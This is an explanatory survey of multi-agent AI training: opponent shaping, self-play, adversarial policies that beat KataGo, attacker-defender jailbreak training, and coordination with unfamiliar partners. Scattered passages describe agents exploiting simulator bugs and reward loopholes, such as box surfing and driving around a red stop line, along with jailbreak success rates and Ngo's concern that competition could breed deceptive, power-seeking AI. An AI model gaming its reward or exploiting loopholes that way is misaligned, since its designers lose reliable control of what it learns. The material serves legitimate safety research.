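It's hard to distinguish legitimate influence from manipulation by the mathematics alone. LOLA's extra term has the same form whether an agent uses it to reward a partner for keeping promises or to exploit the partner's slow learning. Deception, as in the coin game, is easier to judge. Even honest reciprocity can harm outsiders, for example when two sellers use it to keep prices high.

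Learners can defend themselves against extortion by refusing to adapt to it. *Outlearning extortioners* argues that such "unbending" strategies can foster fairness and cooperation, because a learning extortioner may find that it earns more from a fair deal. Refusing is hard for a customer who needs the product today. Extortion is also harder to discourage when out-earning the other player brings an extra reward, as it might for companies competing for market share, according to *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*.

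### Unequal power and larger groups

Mutual extortion leads to cooperation only if each side can make the other worse off. Suppose a large buyer has other suppliers, so that mutual defection with a small seller earns it 2.9 a round instead of 1. The seller plays tit-for-tat, and the discount factor is 0.9. Cooperating forever is worth 30 to the buyer. Defecting forever is now worth 5 + 0.9 × 2.9/0.1 = 31.1 instead of 14, so the seller's threat to stop cooperating no longer deters the buyer.

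An agent can also have more power because it learns better. In the experiments, agents with similar abilities often learned to cooperate, but a shaper usually exploited a naive learner. The naive learner didn't always end up worse off overall. In a game by Meulemans and colleagues in which two agents harvest apples and clean a polluted river, naive learners did more of the cleaning but still earned more with the new shaper than with earlier ones. Even so, a customer with a weaker agent can't rely on the stronger agent to share the gains fairly.

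Larger groups are harder to shape. *Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi et al., 2023) tested groups of three to five players in four games. A single shaper often raised the group's total reward compared with naive learning, but the benefit shrank as the group grew. In the prisoner's dilemma, the group did best when about a third of its members were shapers. With more shapers than that, the total fell because they exploited the naive learners so heavily. More shapers helped in a game where only one player had to clear snow, but in games that required most of the players to cooperate, shapers generally failed to coordinate.

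Part of the problem is that an agent in a group can't easily punish only the defector. With two agents, withholding cooperation hurts only the defector, but in a group that shares a fishery, overfishing in retaliation hurts everyone. The version of Advantage Alignment for several agents, which *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) applies to investment, has a similar limitation. It multiplies the sum of the other agents' advantages by a single measure of how well the agent has been doing, so the extra term doesn't distinguish an agent that caused a loss from one that didn't. Shaping is more likely to work in a large market if agents deal with each other in pairs and can remember who cheated them.

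## Training against copies and rivals

In self-play, an agent trains against current or past copies of itself, so it always has an opponent of about its own strength. Self-play has produced programs that beat the best human players at Go and chess, and developers now use it to train driving software and language models. Agents trained this way become very good at playing opponents like themselves, but they can lose badly to other kinds.

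### Opponents as a source of harder tasks

In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) use a one-player version of Go to explain the appeal of self-play. The player puts black stones on a 19-by-19 board to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to place the stones along the edge, and once the player finds it, there is nothing left to learn. With a second player, whose white stones get in the way, the game becomes Go, which people have studied for thousands of years.

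Leibo and colleagues call the process an autocurriculum, a sequence of challenges that learners create for each other by adapting. When one player finds a better strategy, the other's best response changes, so it has something new to learn. What it learns then changes the task for the first player. This non-stationarity can help by pushing learners out of mediocre strategies they would otherwise have kept.

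The tasks don't necessarily get harder. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, players can cycle endlessly through the same three strategies. Something similar happens in more complex games if an agent forgets how to beat its earlier versions, because strategies it had overcome start to work again. Leibo and colleagues note that successful self-play programs therefore usually train against a large and varied set of past versions as well as the latest one.

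### Hide-and-seek

The best-known demonstration is a hide-and-seek game run at OpenAI and described in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). One to three hiders and one to three seekers moved around a simulated area with walls, boxes and ramps. At each time step, the hiders received a reward of 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. The seekers couldn't move for the first 40% of the game, and no agent received any reward then. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, but weren't rewarded for doing so.

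At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them. Another 75 million games later, the seekers learned to move ramps up to the shelters and jump in. After 10 million more, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there before the seekers could move.

Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last stage. But by 380 million games, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp onto the box, and "surf" it to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't standing on the ground, and a box they were holding moved with them. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before building.

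Two of the six stages therefore depended on a flaw in the simulator. Agents also exploited other inaccuracies in the physics, and some hiders left the play area behind a shield of boxes. Competition rewards any strategy that beats the current opponent, even one the designer did not mean to allow. This makes self-play useful for finding bugs but risky for training an agent in a simulator that has them.

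The agents' skills were also less general than they appear in the videos. Baker and colleagues retrained them on five new tasks with the same kinds of objects. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both agents trained from scratch and agents trained to explore on three tasks, including placing boxes on marked spots. They did slightly worse than the agents trained to explore at counting hidden boxes. They also learned to build a shelter around an object a little more slowly than agents starting from scratch, even though the hiders had practised shelter building most.

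### Learning to drive in simulated traffic

Driving is a more practical use of self-play. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) introduces Gigaflow, a simulator in which up to 150 cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians share a map and try to reach their own destinations. One network with 6 million parameters controls all of them. It trained on 1.6 billion km of driving, or about 9,500 years' worth, in under ten days on a single machine with eight processors. At the reported cost of less than $5 per million km, the training cost less than $8,000.

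Gigaflow gives each agent its own random reward weights for collisions, red lights, comfort and other factors, so the agents don't all drive the same way. Some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. An agent can see its own weights but not those of others, so it has to learn to cope with drivers whose intentions it doesn't know.

The network was trained without human driving data, but it beat the best specialised systems on three standard driving tests. In one of them, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged only five of these to be avoidable and its own fault. In a long simulation, it averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, compared with about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for human drivers in the United States. This comparison favours the network, because every other road user in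 that simulation was running the same policy with its weights set for safety. In the three standard tests, simple rules rather than live human drivers controlled the other cars, though many of the scenarios came from recordings of real traffic.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) had less success building on this approach in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use them on a real car. On one set of test routes, their two models scored 29 and 30 out of 100, compared with Gigaflow's 93. However, the models had much less experience than Gigaflow, at 57 and 630 simulated years, and had not trained on the kind of map used in the test.

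The researchers inspected 110 red-light violations by the driver that was better at completing routes, though it had only 57 years of practice. Most came from a difference in how the test and the training simulator defined a violation, but in 16% the car exploited a loophole. The simulator penalised cars for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the car went around it through the oncoming lane. Some cars also got stuck while overtaking, when they and an oncoming vehicle both braked and neither did anything to resolve the standoff.

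The cars learned to give way, although they got no reward specifically for doing so. Sisask and colleagues watched 117 cases where a car broke the rule at a stop sign. In 62%, the car had nobody to give way to, and in another 24% it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. The remaining 14% were dangerous. Self-play taught the cars to follow the rule where it prevents crashes, but not at empty junctions, where stopping earned no reward.

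Self-driving cars trained only with copies of themselves might also learn conventions that fail with people. For example, they might let the faster car go first through a narrow gap, which goes wrong when a human driver expects something else. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn that pure self-play can produce such "alien" conventions, and add a small amount of human driving data to prevent them. *SPACeR* (2025) instead rewards the learner for staying close to a model of human driving.

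These methods are developing quickly. *SHRED* (2026) gives vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians their own rewards and ways of moving, and *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains driving agents on simple rendered images instead of lists of nearby objects. At least one company, PlusAI, uses self-play commercially, and its *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the method as part of how it trains autonomous trucks.

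### Language models that play games

Self-play can also train language models to reason. In SPIRAL, a 2025 method by Bo Liu, Leon Guertler and colleagues, one model plays both sides of simple text games and learns from who wins. One game, Kuhn poker, has three cards and a single round of betting. The player who goes first loses about 0.06 of a chip per hand on average, even if both play perfectly. SPIRAL therefore keeps a separate average result for each seat and reinforces play that beats it.

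After training only on Kuhn poker, a model with 4 billion parameters did 8.6% better on maths tests and 8.4% better on general reasoning tests. It also outperformed a model trained to imitate 25,000 expert games. But the poker-trained model started as a base model, which has had little training in answering questions, and almost any practice can bring out abilities such a model already has. A model that had already been trained to reason gained only 2.0% on average from SPIRAL.

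MARSHAL, by Huining Yuan, Zelai Xu and colleagues (also 2025), adds a cooperative game, a small version of Hanabi. It improved results by up to 28.7% on games the model hadn't practised, and helped when several copies worked together on maths problems. These are small models, so the results don't show how much self-play would add to a frontier model.

### Is multi-agent training the route to general intelligence?

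In *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* (2021), the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that multi-agent training is one of the most likely ways to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). His main argument was an analogy with human evolution. Competition gave our ancestors challenges at about the right level of difficulty, and cooperation led them to develop language and accumulate knowledge. He added that autocurricula had been crucial for game-playing systems such as AlphaGo, so they might be for AGI too. Ngo stressed that he didn't believe all eight claims as stated.

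So far, developers have mostly trained frontier language models in other ways. They train a model to predict enormous amounts of human text, then to give answers that people prefer, and then to solve problems with checkable answers, such as maths and programming tasks. In most of this training, the model works alone on tasks written by people or programs, with no rival that improves as it does.

Ngo's claim was mostly wrong as a prediction of how AI would reach its present abilities, but his analogy may still be partly right. Human text is a product of the competition and cooperation he describes, so a language model gets much of the benefit without repeating the process. Developers may also come to rely on self-play if they run short of tasks that are hard enough for their models.

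Ngo also called multi-agent training one of the most dangerous routes, because competition may be what made humans deceptive, manipulative and hungry for power. One objection in the replies to the post was that honesty also evolved among competing humans. A response to it was that honesty needs particular conditions, such as an advantage for honest groups, which training may not provide. Some experiments on language models have found that competitive training worsens their conduct. But the human text used to train these models already contains a great deal about deception, so avoiding multi-agent training wouldn't prevent deception.

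His third claim, that the usual safety methods won't work in this kind of training, has better support. Those methods mostly rely on choosing a safe reward function. In hide-and-seek, the reward depended only on who could see whom, and nobody could have predicted box surfing from it.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

Adam Gleave and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Policies* (2019) that self-play can leave an agent badly prepared for an unfamiliar opponent. They took simulated humanoid robots that others had trained by self-play in games such as running past a blocker, froze each robot's policy, and trained a new opponent, called an adversarial policy, to beat it. Some of the new blockers simply fell over and lay in odd positions, and the runner fell over too, without being touched. The runner did much better when the researchers hid the blocker's position from it.

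These robots weren't very good at their games, so a stronger agent might have been safe. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They froze the program and trained a challenger against it, as Littman did with his soccer players. The challenger could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights.

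The first challenger tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the challenger was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search ahead. Wang and colleagues then blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained a second challenger, which lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

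KataGo lost less often when it searched more positions, but it still lost most games. The second challenger won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, already a superhuman level, and 72% when KataGo examined 10 million, which can take more than an hour per move. Training the challenger took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

The challenger plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs, but it exploits one mistake that KataGo makes, and people can exploit it too. One member of the team, an experienced Go player, studied the challenger's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would almost never lose.

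### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings, and the new versions soon stopped losing to the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against each defended program. The second defence alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's type of network, which processes the board in small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly.

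| Defence | New attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, late 2023 | A trick without rings | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Freshly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
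| Vision transformer | Ring with small groups inside | 65,536 | 78% |

Training the attacker in the first row took 6% as much computation as training its victim, and training the new one in the fourth row took less than 5%. The defences did make attacks harder, and the fourth-row attacker won only 4% of games once the program examined 4,096 positions per move. But the program had learned only about the particular rings it had seen, not the general idea that rings can be captured. A human beginner can learn to defend against all of them from a short explanation.

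The results also show why a developer can easily be too optimistic. Defending against any one fixed attack took little effort, and the program from the nine rounds lost only a few percent of its games to attackers it had already faced. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that a network mixing the two designs cut the success rate of the original ring attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. That is a real improvement, but an attacker trained against the new network is a harder test.

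Even Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, needed a head start to beat KataGo in a match through ordinary play. In July 2026, he won two games to one with two extra stones, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金*. The deciding game was a steady contest over territory. A player who knew KataGo's blind spot could give a KataGo bot a nine-stone head start and still win.

### Why the equilibrium guarantee didn't protect KataGo

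In theory, self-play should prevent this. Some idealised versions of it provably converge to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games such as Go. An equilibrium policy has zero exploitability, so even an opponent playing a best response to it can't do better than the value of the game (the result when both sides play perfectly). If the players take each colour equally often, that value is a 50% win rate. A challenger that wins 97.3% of games therefore shows that KataGo's exploitability is at least 47.3 percentage points, out of a possible 50.

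The proofs don't apply to KataGo, because they assume conditions such as exact best responses and unlimited training. Developers hope that a very strong program is at least close to equilibrium. If "close" means low exploitability, the program is safe, since no opponent can gain more than that small amount. But nobody can compute the exploitability of a Go program, because the game has around 10¹⁷² possible states. Developers can measure how well the program plays against the opponents they have, but it can play those opponents extremely well even if its exploitability is very high.

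The reason is that opponents influence which positions come up. Write δ(s) for what an agent's mistake in position s costs it, and d(s) for how often that position arises. The expected cost of its mistakes per game is

$$L = \sum_s d(s)\,\delta(s).$$

Suppose the agent plays perfectly except in one kind of winning position, from which it always loses, and that this position arises in one self-play game out of 10,000 (an invented figure). The agent then loses only 0.01% of its self-play games through this mistake, so training does little to correct it. An opponent that can steer 97% of games into that position wins all of those games. The policy and δ are the same against this opponent as in self-play, but d is different.

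Copies may also fail to exploit the mistake when the position does arise. If KataGo wrongly rates a ring as safe, its copy does too and doesn't attack it. Tseng and colleagues suggest that playing only one opponent that reasons the same way may discourage the exploration that would reveal the error. Both they and Wang's group recommend trying methods that have worked in poker and the board game Stratego, as well as training against a varied population of agents, which requires more computation.

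Outside two-player zero-sum games, even an exact equilibrium doesn't protect an agent against others that deviate from it. Hunting stag is an equilibrium policy in the stag hunt, but it earns nothing if the partner hunts hare. Driving is a mixed-motive game with many players, so a driving policy could be in exact equilibrium with its copies and still crash into someone who drives differently.

### Training attackers and defenders together

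Language models have a similar problem with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to produce harmful content. The usual remedy is to collect these prompts and train the model to refuse them, which is like training KataGo on known rings. Natasha Jaques argued in *LLM Safety is a Multi-agent Problem*, a 2026 talk at the machine learning conference ICLR, that this treats the user as a static environment, when users adapt and look for their best response. Someone whose request is refused can rephrase it and tell others what worked.

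This is clearly true of attackers. Most other users adapt too, but they aren't trying to defeat the model, so a zero-sum game describes them poorly. Jaques's broader point also applies to them, since she argues that language models distort people's writing because training ignores how users adapt.

Her proposed solution is to train an attacker and a defender together. The attacker writes prompts and earns a reward when the response is harmful, and the defender earns a reward when it is safe. As the defender improves, the attacker has to find new weaknesses, so the two create an autocurriculum. Self-RedTeam, which Jaques published with Mickel Liu and others in 2025, has one model play both roles. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) introduces a later method, AdvGame, which uses two separate models and drops the assumption that their interests are exactly opposed. The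 table shows how often different attacks succeeded:

| Attack | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable prompts, first method | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| Readable prompts, second method | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| Automated search that need not produce readable text | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |
| AdvGame's own attacker | 55.6% | 40.9% | 11.3% |

These are good results, particularly because the first three attacks adapted to each model instead of reusing a fixed list of prompts. But AdvGame's attacker had trained alongside the defender. The Go experiments suggest a harder test, in which researchers freeze the defender and train a new attacker against it for as long as is practical.

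Jaques says the multi-agent procedure can produce a "provably safe" language model. The argument for such a guarantee starts from a game in which the defender earns 1 for a safe response and −1 for a harmful one, and the attacker earns the opposite. The defender can always refuse, which is safe, so it can secure 1 whatever the attacker writes. An equilibrium policy must earn at least that much, so at equilibrium the defender responds safely to every prompt.

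The proof needs several assumptions:

1. Training reaches an exact equilibrium. Attack success rates of 7% to 41% show that neither of these defenders did.
2. The judge that decides which responses are safe is always right. If it misses some kind of harm, the defender can be perfect by the judge's standard and still cause that harm.
3. The game includes everything a real attacker can do. A proof about single prompts doesn't cover long conversations, or a harmful task split into harmless-looking requests.
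4. Safety comes before everything else in the reward. A model that refuses every request is safe but useless, and once the reward also counts helpfulness, the best policy may accept a little risk in exchange for more of it.

Even with a perfect judge, the first assumption would be a serious obstacle. Go has fixed rules, a clear winner and at most a few hundred legal moves per turn, yet a new attacker could still beat a program trained through nine rounds of attack and defence. In those experiments, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, so faster ways of finding attacks would help defenders too. The Go programs were frozen, but developers of language models can watch for new attacks after release and update the model. They can't do this for copies of a model whose weights they have published.

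## Working with partners never met in training

A partner that learned to do the job differently can run into an agent's weak spots by accident, while an opponent has to search for them. This affects any system that works with people or with other companies' agents, since its developer can't train it with all of them beforehand.

In zero-shot coordination, developers train their agents separately, and the agents then have to cooperate at their first meeting. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, framed this as a question for designers who know that their agents will meet but not in what task, so they can agree in advance on a general training method but not on what to do in the task. In ad hoc teamwork, an older and closely related problem, an agent joins teammates it doesn't know, such as a robot joining a soccer team, and usually learns about them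 as it plays. Those teammates may not have prepared for strangers. According to *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026), most work on ad hoc teamwork assumes that everyone has the same reward.

### Which side of the road

Suppose two cars meet on an unmarked road, and each can keep to its left or its right. Both earn 1 if they choose the same side and 0 if they don't. Both keeping left and both keeping right are equilibria, and which one self-play reaches depends on chance. If left happens to do slightly better in the first few rounds, both copies choose it more often, which makes it better still, until they always choose left.

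The training has worked perfectly by its own measure, because the copies earn 1 every time. But if a second company trains its cars the same way, they have an even chance of choosing right, and then they will fail every time they meet the first company's cars. Longer tasks contain many choices like this. With ten independent choices between two equally good options, two separately trained agents have about a one in a thousand chance of agreeing on all of them.

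Hu and colleagues used Hanabi, a card game that depends on hints, to measure how much worse agents play with partners they never met in training. They trained 12 agents with a leading self-play method. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with their training partners and 2.52 with each other. In one pair, an agent hinted at a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

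### Cooking with people

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people have the same trouble with such agents. It used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns both cooks 20 points.

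Some agents trained in self-play or in a population of similar agents, while others trained with a model of people. To make this model, Carroll and colleagues recorded 12 to 17 usable games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens and trained a network to imitate the players. The agent then played with this network as its partner and learned a good response to it through ordinary reinforcement learning.

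Sixty people each played in all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agents trained with the human model did better than both other kinds in three kitchens, and about as well as the better of those kinds in the other two. The overall advantage was statistically significant, but smaller than in simulation.

The self-play agents had rigid habits. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they acted as if all traffic went one way and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only one and sometimes stood waiting for its soup while the person filled the other. People learned to work around these habits, which may be why the gap was smaller than in simulation.

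Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their result. The imitation acts more randomly than a trained agent, so it takes its partner into more varied situations, and that practice might help even if the imitation is nothing like a person. They thought this unlikely, but suggested testing it by training a single self-play agent on many different kitchens.

### Other-play

Hu and colleagues proposed other-play, a method that discourages agents from relying on arbitrary choices. In their example, two players who can't communicate each pull one of ten levers, and they get a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play settles on one of the nine because they give the higher reward. But two strangers who have each settled on one of the nine match only one time in nine, so their average reward is 0.11. If both pull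 the tenth lever, they get 0.9 every time.

Other-play finds this solution by using the task's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling it that leave everything important unchanged. Swapping two of the nine equal levers is a symmetry. Swapping one of them with the tenth isn't, because the payoffs differ. Write J for the pair's expected return and φ for a relabelling drawn at random from the set of symmetries Φ. Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), and other-play maximises

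$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\; J\bigl(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2)\bigr).$$

Each agent sees its own randomly relabelled version of every training game. If both copies learn to pull "lever 3", they usually pull different levers, so training stops rewarding the habit. The 0.9 lever is the only one they can both recognise.

The colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, so Hu and colleagues shuffled them. They also tried an existing improvement to self-play, in which the agent predicts whether each of its cards is playable.

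| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

In a small test, twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, a large difference.

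Other-play can't help when every option has a symmetric and equally good counterpart. On the unmarked road, left and right are mirror images, so every policy earns 0.5 under the formula above. Drivers need a rule from outside the game, such as a traffic law. Hu and colleagues also proved that other-play is the best rule for designers to agree on, but the result assumes that both designers use it, and people haven't made any such agreement.

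Other-play also requires the symmetries to be known beforehand. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, point out that finding them is computationally hard. They got competitive results without using symmetries, by training all the levels of level-k reasoning at once. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) keeps the idea of other-play but learns a broader set of symmetries.

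### Varied partners and varied kitchens

Another remedy is to train an agent with many different partners. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes one such method, fictitious co-play. Developers first train several pairs of agents from different random starting points and save copies from the beginning, middle and end of training, so that the collection includes unskilled partners as well as skilled ones. A new agent then learns a best response to the whole collection. Other methods reward the partners for behaving differently from each other, or randomly bias each partner toward certain behaviors.

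People don't always play for the highest score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person in Overcooked who wants to make tomato soup. An agent trained by fictitious co-play added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless. All its partners in training had been learning to maximise the score, so it had never trained with one who had that preference.

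Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, ran essentially the experiment that Carroll and colleagues had suggested. Their agent trained only with itself, but in kitchens from a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ layouts. In a study with 80 people, it did better than agents trained by fictitious co-play, even though those agents had trained in the two test kitchens and it had never seen them. In 100 new kitchens, agents trained by fictitious co-play in a single kitchen earned no reward.

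This is good evidence for the explanation that Carroll and colleagues had doubted. Much of the trouble agents have with strangers may come from the unfamiliar situations that strangers cause. A third method, E3T, which was trained in the test kitchens, still scored higher with people. But people preferred working with Jha and colleagues' agent, which bumped into them less often.

In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both the partners and the kitchens. Their agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which it can't do well without anticipating its partner. In tests with 73 people in two kitchens, it scored higher than five earlier methods, including Jha and colleagues'. It also learned to estimate a partner's skill. With a skilled partner it put its onion in the nearest pot, and with a beginner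 it used the pot it could fill without help. However, the comparison left out E3T, so it doesn't show which method scores highest with people.

Other recent work looks for easier ways to create variety. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) creates new situations by blocking off parts of the existing task. *PopGen* (2026) uses partners written as computer code and has the agent practise more often with those it handles badly.

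### An ambulance on a two-lane road

Language models have an advantage with unfamiliar partners because their training data describes human conventions, including traffic rules. But models trained on different rules can still clash. Hammond and colleagues tested this by training one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which they gave as moving left. Another model described road scenes in which an ambulance approached from behind on a two-lane road, and each copy chose what its car should do. The cars blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations. Two copies without the extra training blocked it in 2 of 40.

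The experiment is small, the models are old, and choosing "move to the right lane" from a written description is very different from controlling a car. The result is also partly built in, since the training taught the two models opposite rules. Still, it shows how making each system better at following its own rules can make a pair of them worse, even though each car would have been fine among cars that followed the same rules.

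Agents with the same goal can often avoid this if one announces its plan and the others follow. But talking takes time, which they may not have with an ambulance behind them, and they first have to realise that there is something to agree on.

### Newer models, same problem

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, found that much newer models often fail to notice this. In one of their games, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall between them so that Bob can see the animal. If they had agreed on a code, using the light would earn them 10 points. With a stranger, the light could mean either animal, so a guess based on it is worth 0 on average. Alice's best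 choice is then to remove the wall, which guarantees the pair 5 points.

In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, then chose "on" for cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, concluded that "on" naturally meant dog.

More capable models didn't reliably do better. Qwen3-14B, a small model, nearly always removed the wall, while the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on whichever animal it saw. More reasoning helped Claude Opus 5, which removed the wall 74% of the time at high effort and never at low effort, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it only 11% of the time at high effort. Developers have since released stronger models, but these results give little reason to assume that the problem will disappear by itself.

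A short shared instruction to avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention did help. With it, every pairing in a test of four models earned exactly 5. But in a ten-round version, where two players have time to work out a code, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast took the safe option every round and earned 50. Without the instruction, they had averaged about 83 and 96 when playing with copies of themselves.

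Caution can also cause failures. Hayler and colleagues mention a video of two Waymo cars at a narrow passage, each yielding to the other. Yielding works with human drivers, who then go ahead, but not when both cars do it.

### Partners who may be lying

The partners described so far were all honest. In August 2026, Anthropic published two tests of how its models handle information from other agents. In the first, a model made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a set rate about things that mattered to the decision. Nobody warned the model about the lies, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so it could identify the liar from contradictions between them. Claude Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy as the lies became more frequent, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

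The second test used groups of four agents, who discussed two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option. Each agent also had facts of its own, and these pointed decisively to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. A single agent that had all the facts was nearly always right, so the facts weren't too hard.

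Making a model more suspicious would help in the first test, where the other agents are rivals, and hurt in the second, where they are honest colleagues. Suppose that in each test the model hears 100 claims that contradict what it believes and that nobody else can confirm. In this invented example, 40 of the rivals' claims are true, and 95 of the colleagues' claims are. If the model believes every claim, it is right 40 times among rivals and 95 times among colleagues. If it believes none, it is right 60 times among rivals and 5 times among colleagues.

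The agent needs a way to tell the two situations apart. People can rely on reputations, courts and colleagues who remember past behavior, but Anthropic points out that agents don't yet have equivalents. A model can still be good at both tasks, as Mythos 5 was, if it gets better at judging which claims to believe.

Both tests are incomplete. A group can fail because other members ignore an agent's evidence or because the agent never shares it, and more trust would fix only the first problem. A scout that lies at a fixed rate is also easier to catch than one that stays honest for months and lies once, when the stakes are high.

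### Testing with strangers

DeepMind released Melting Pot in 2021 to test learned agents with co-players they had never met. Researchers can train their agents in one of its games for as long as they like. In the test, those agents play alongside a background population that DeepMind trained separately. The agents under test may be the majority, with a few strangers among them, or a single agent may join an established group. The score is the average reward of the agents under test. A second version, from 2022, has more than 50 games and more than 250 test scenarios, many of them mixed-motive.

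Concordia, a later framework from Google DeepMind, supports similar tests for language models. The agents describe the actions they attempt in ordinary language, and another model acts as game master and determines what happens. A 2024 contest used it to test agents with unfamiliar co-players in situations such as haggling and choosing a pub. Hayler and colleagues' games are much simpler, and most isolate one difficulty, so it is easier to see why an agent failed.

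Hayler and colleagues call success in their games "necessary but not sufficient" for coordination in the real world, which seems right for this kind of test in general. If an agent can't get past an unfamiliar partner in a simulated tunnel five squares long, there is little reason to trust it on a narrow street. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because test designers choose or build the co-players themselves, and the ones the agent meets in deployment keep changing after the test. If designers could draw 60 co-players at random from those it will meet, and the agent succeeded with all of them, its developer could be about 95% confident that it fails with fewer than 5% of that population.

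Test scores can also mislead. Researchers often test an agent with others trained by the same method from different random starting points. Jha and colleagues warn that these agents may all learn the same habit, such as always walking clockwise, and so do well together but be unable to work with anyone else. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) also notes the criticism that standard tests can fail to separate coordination from other difficulties. In Overcooked, for example, an agent may fail only because a stranger led it into an unfamiliar corner of the kitchen.

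An average score can also hide rare disasters. In one of Hayler and colleagues' games, a pair of agents that earns 10 in 80% of rounds and nothing in the rest has the same average as a pair that always earns 8. If the agents were cars that had to let an ambulance through, the second pair would clearly be better, so a test should report how often agents fail as well as their average score.

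## What language models learn from multi-agent training

A developer that trains several language models together can give them all the same reward, reward each for its own contribution, or reward whichever does best against the others. Will Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that models are likely to learn different bad habits under each scheme. Some of these habits have appeared in real models, while others are still guesses.

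### Three ways to reward a group

The best-documented kind of multi-agent training is subagent training, in which a model learns to carry out work that another model assigns. OpenAI teaches its frontier models to launch a few subagents, divide a task among them and exchange information through an official collaboration tool. Anderson classifies this as fully cooperative training and thinks it can make agents defer to each other too readily.

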